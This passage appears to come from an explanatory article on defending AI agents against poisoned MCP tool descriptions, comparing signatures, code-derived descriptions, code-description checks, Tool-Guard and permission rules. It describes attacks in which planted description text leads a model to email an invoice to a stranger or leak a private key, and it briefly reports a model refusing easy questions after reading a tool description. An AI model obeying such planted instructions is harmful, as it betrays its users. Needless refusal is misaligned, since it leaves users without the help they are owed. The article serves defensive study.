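But descriptions seldom change. A host can save each distinct description once and give it a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. For each model call, it needs to save only the hashes, in order. With 50 tools and 32 bytes per hash, 1,000 calls would take 1.6 megabytes. This largely answers OpenTelemetry's objection about size. The host still has to keep the text, because a hash can be used to check whether two descriptions are identical but not to recover a lost one.

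Protecting privacy in the logs is harder. OpenTelemetry warns that messages to and from the model are likely to contain personal data. Tool arguments can be even more sensitive. In Invariant Labs' file-theft attack, the model put a private key in one of the arguments, so a complete log would contain a second copy of the key.

A reasonable compromise is for a host to keep tool descriptions from public servers longer than conversations, and to let fewer people read the conversations. These descriptions contain no information about the user, so keeping them for a long time carries little risk. Once the conversations are deleted, an investigator could still find out which ones included a malicious description but could no longer rerun them exactly.

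Some prompts and tool descriptions are confidential. A company's system message may contain business rules, and the descriptions of its internal tools may reveal how its systems work, so outside auditors might need to examine them on the company's own computers. A malicious description also remains malicious when saved, so an AI system that reads the logs could be vulnerable to the same instructions.

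### Signed descriptions

A record helps after an incident, but checking the descriptions themselves could prevent one. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed an extension to MCP that would let clients verify who wrote a description and whether it has changed.

1. The tool's provider signs the whole definition with a private key, including the description, parameters, version number and permissions.
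2. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key. It can hide or block a tool whose signature is missing or wrong.
3. The user approves the tool, and the client saves the version and a hash of the definition.
4. If the provider changes the definition, it has to issue a new signed version, and the client asks the user to approve it.
5. If the text has changed but the version number hasn't, the client treats this as tampering and asks again.

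This would help in the invoice example because the currency server changed its description after the firm had approved it. It would also make hijacked servers less useful to attackers, since someone who took over an abandoned GitHub account would not have the original owner's private key.

Bhatt and colleagues provide sample code and a security analysis but no measurements of how many attacks the system stops. In Jamshidi and colleagues' tests, signatures alone prevented only a minority of unsafe calls.

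A signature proves that the text is unchanged, but the text can still be harmful. The currency server's owner could have validly signed the false rule about emails. Bhatt and colleagues claim that their system counters tool poisoning, but by that they mean a malicious tool that impersonates a trusted one. Their claim doesn't cover malicious instructions that a tool's real owner wrote.

The system also relies on users to read what they approve. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that repeated approval requests would need careful design. The system can include a hash of a tool's technical interface, so changing the interface would also require approval. But a provider could still change the code behind an unchanged interface without affecting the signature.

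### Descriptions written from the code

In their paper on TRUSTDESC, Ye and colleagues take a different approach and discard the author's description. Their system writes a new one from the tool's source code, in three stages:

1. It finds the code that the tool can actually run and removes the rest.
2. It deletes comments, shortens long names, removes promotional words from the remaining names, and has a language model describe what the code does.
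3. It turns the claims in the new description into small tasks, runs the tool on them, and removes any claim that fails.

The third stage corrected a mistake in the description of a spreadsheet tool. The language model had written that the tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the system tried a formula without the sign, the tool returned an error, so the system changed the description to require it.

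Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 MCP servers on 208 tasks. An assistant completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original tool descriptions and an average of 87.7% with new ones written by models. Half of the tasks were based on the new descriptions, which may have favored those descriptions. Still, for each model that wrote descriptions, at most two of the 208 tasks succeeded only with the originals.

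Writing a description took an average of 26 seconds and cost about one cent with Gemini 3 Flash. It cost about 11 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool's owner or user pays this once per version.

The researchers also applied the system to seven published attacks, five with explicit malicious instructions and two with misleading claims. None of that wording appeared in the new descriptions. They checked by reading the descriptions and did not rerun the attacks, but the check is fairly convincing because a model can't follow an instruction that never enters its context.

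The system's main limitation is that it needs the source code. Many owners run their servers on their own computers and never share the code. Ye and colleagues drew 20 servers at random and had to remove eight because they were remote or required paid accounts. Their method also assumes that the code itself isn't malicious.

An attacker could still try to influence the new description through function and variable names. The researchers had a language model refine such names over 15 rounds to make an assistant prefer the altered tool to the original. The assistant chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The rate didn't rise steadily, so the attacker wasn't learning to choose more effective names, although the highest result suggests that some names may have had an effect.

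An accurate description can also change a model's behaviour in unwanted ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped answering easy questions when its context included an accurate description of a narrow tool. A description generated from the tool's code might well have the same effect.

### Comparing a description with the code

*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) describes a method that keeps the tool author's description but checks it against the code. A language model summarises what the code does, compares the summary with the description, and flags any action or requirement that the code doesn't support. A rule about email recipients would stand out in a currency converter's description because nothing in the code involves email.

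The researchers tested this on 503 tools, 377 with poisoned descriptions and 126 harmless. The results depended heavily on which model did the checking.

| Model doing the check | Accuracy | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 93.8% | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.1% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Phi-4 | 88.3% | 3.7% | 31.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.7% | 56.2% | 15.1% |
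| Vicuna 7B | 23.1% | 98.1% | 0.8% |

The 93.8% score is less impressive because three-quarters of the tools were poisoned, so a program that flagged every tool would have scored 75%. Most tools that people install are presumably harmless, so the false alarm rate matters more in practice. At 12.7%, a user with 30 harmless tools would see about four flagged.

Access to the code reduced false alarms. When Qwen3 8B checked the descriptions alone, it flagged every poisoned tool but also 91.3% of the harmless ones. With the code, it flagged 9.5% of the harmless tools.

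Song and colleagues checked the best model's errors by hand and counted 15 false alarms and 16 missed attacks. (These counts give rates of 11.9% and 4.2%, slightly different from those in the table.) In 14 of the false alarms, the test tool was described as performing a real function, but its code only simulated it. Finished tools might therefore cause fewer false alarms. But honest descriptions sometimes include instructions that aren't in the code, such as advice to add up the basket with another tool before using a payment tool.

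In 14 of the missed attacks, the checking model failed to detect the malicious instruction. In the other two, the malicious text disrupted the model so that it produced no usable verdict. A host could handle such cases by rejecting any tool that doesn't get a clear verdict.

Like TRUSTDESC, this method doesn't work on a remote server that keeps its code private. It also checks only whether a tool's description matches its code, so a tool that openly describes a harmful function and performs it will pass. An attacker who controls the code could also add misleading comments to confuse the checking model. Song and colleagues did not test this attack.

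### Isolating tools from one another

Tool-Guard lets the model read the descriptions and then checks each call before the host runs it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, designed it for attacks in which one tool's description affects the use of another. In the invoice example, it would work like this:

1. The model reads both descriptions and writes a call to the email tool with the stranger's address.
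2. A language model checks whether the call fits the user's task and whether its arguments come from the user's request or an earlier tool result. It doesn't read any tool descriptions, so the malicious text can't influence it directly.
3. The stranger's address fails the check, and the host doesn't run the call.
4. Tool-Guard moves the email tool into a separate group. The model then plans the next step twice, once with only the descriptions in that group and once with only the others.
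5. With the email tool on its own, the model no longer reads the currency tool's description when it fills in the recipient. It can now write a call with Priya's address.

Tool-Guard isolates the tool that seems to have been influenced, and it doesn't need to identify the malicious tool to do so. The assistant can still use the isolated tool.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on two sets of simulated tasks. One, AgentDojo, has 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work. The researchers poisoned about 40% of its tools, choosing ones the assistant rarely used. The table gives averages over five runs with Tool-Guard on.

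| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.8% | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 69.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |

Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 10.3% of tasks. When an automated method refined the malicious text, attacks succeeded in 15.5% of tasks without Tool-Guard and 2.1% with it. These rates are low, but Gemini's results show that an attack can still stop the assistant from completing many of its tasks.

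Most of the protection seems to come from checking the calls. When the researchers kept the check but removed the isolation, the attack success rate for GPT-4o stayed at 2.1%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 58.8% to 26.8%. Isolation mainly lets the assistant keep working after a call fails the check.

Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an assistant without a defence and took about 3.7 times as long. Banking tasks took 15 seconds on average instead of 4.

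The malicious descriptions in these tests were meant to add a call, such as a payment to the attacker. They did not change an argument in a call the user wanted. The check should catch an address with no source, but it could miss a wrong value with an apparently legitimate source. For instance, a description might lead the model to send Priya's invoice to another client whose address appeared in an earlier search result.

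Tool-Guard also checks only tool calls. If a description leads the model to skip a security scan or give a misleading answer, there is no call to check. Shi and colleagues published their study in 2026, but all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### Are strict permissions enough?

Another approach accepts that models will sometimes read malicious text and limits what they can do afterwards. If the firm's assistant could email only the firm's clients, the stranger would never have received the invoice. Such a rule works whether the malicious text is in a tool description, a web page or a document, and nobody has to detect the text. Ordinary software can enforce the rule, so persuading the model isn't enough to break it.

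Bhatt and colleagues include this kind of control in their proposal. Before a call runs, a separate program checks which tool the model is calling, what the tool will do, what it will act on, and circumstances such as the time and the user's department. A rule restricting recipients would have blocked the invoice email.

The permissions that matter here belong to the email tool. Restricting the currency tool's permissions would have achieved nothing, because it influenced the model without running. The proposal also tracks which tools have called each other and blocks forbidden combinations, but this has the same problem, because a tool that is never called doesn't appear in the chain of calls.

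Permissions work much less well when the rules allow the altered call. A malicious description could lead the assistant to send Priya's invoice to a different client, or to change a payment amount while keeping it below the limit. Stricter rules can close some of these gaps, but they also make the assistant less useful. If it can write only to existing clients, it can't send a quotation to a new one.

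The security policies that restrict an agent's tool calls also need protection. Shi and colleagues tested Progent and DRIFT, two systems that generate these policies automatically, by adding text to the poisoned tool descriptions to mislead the policy generators. The systems stopped some attacks, but the attack success rate remained relatively high. Shi and colleagues were comparing these systems with their own, so an independent test would be valuable. In the meantime, it is safer for an administrator to write the most important rules without relying on text from outside tools.

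Most permissions prevent actions rather than require them, so they wouldn't make a coding assistant run a security scan that a malicious description had led it to skip. A host can solve this problem by refusing to publish any code that hasn't passed a scan.

When a description changes only the model's written answer, there may be no action for a permission rule to block. Suppose the currency tool's description leads the assistant to recommend an expensive bank for foreign transfers, and the employee follows the recommendation and opens an account there. The assistant called no tools, so a log of calls would be empty. To find the cause, an investigator would need the answer and the full context the model read before writing it.
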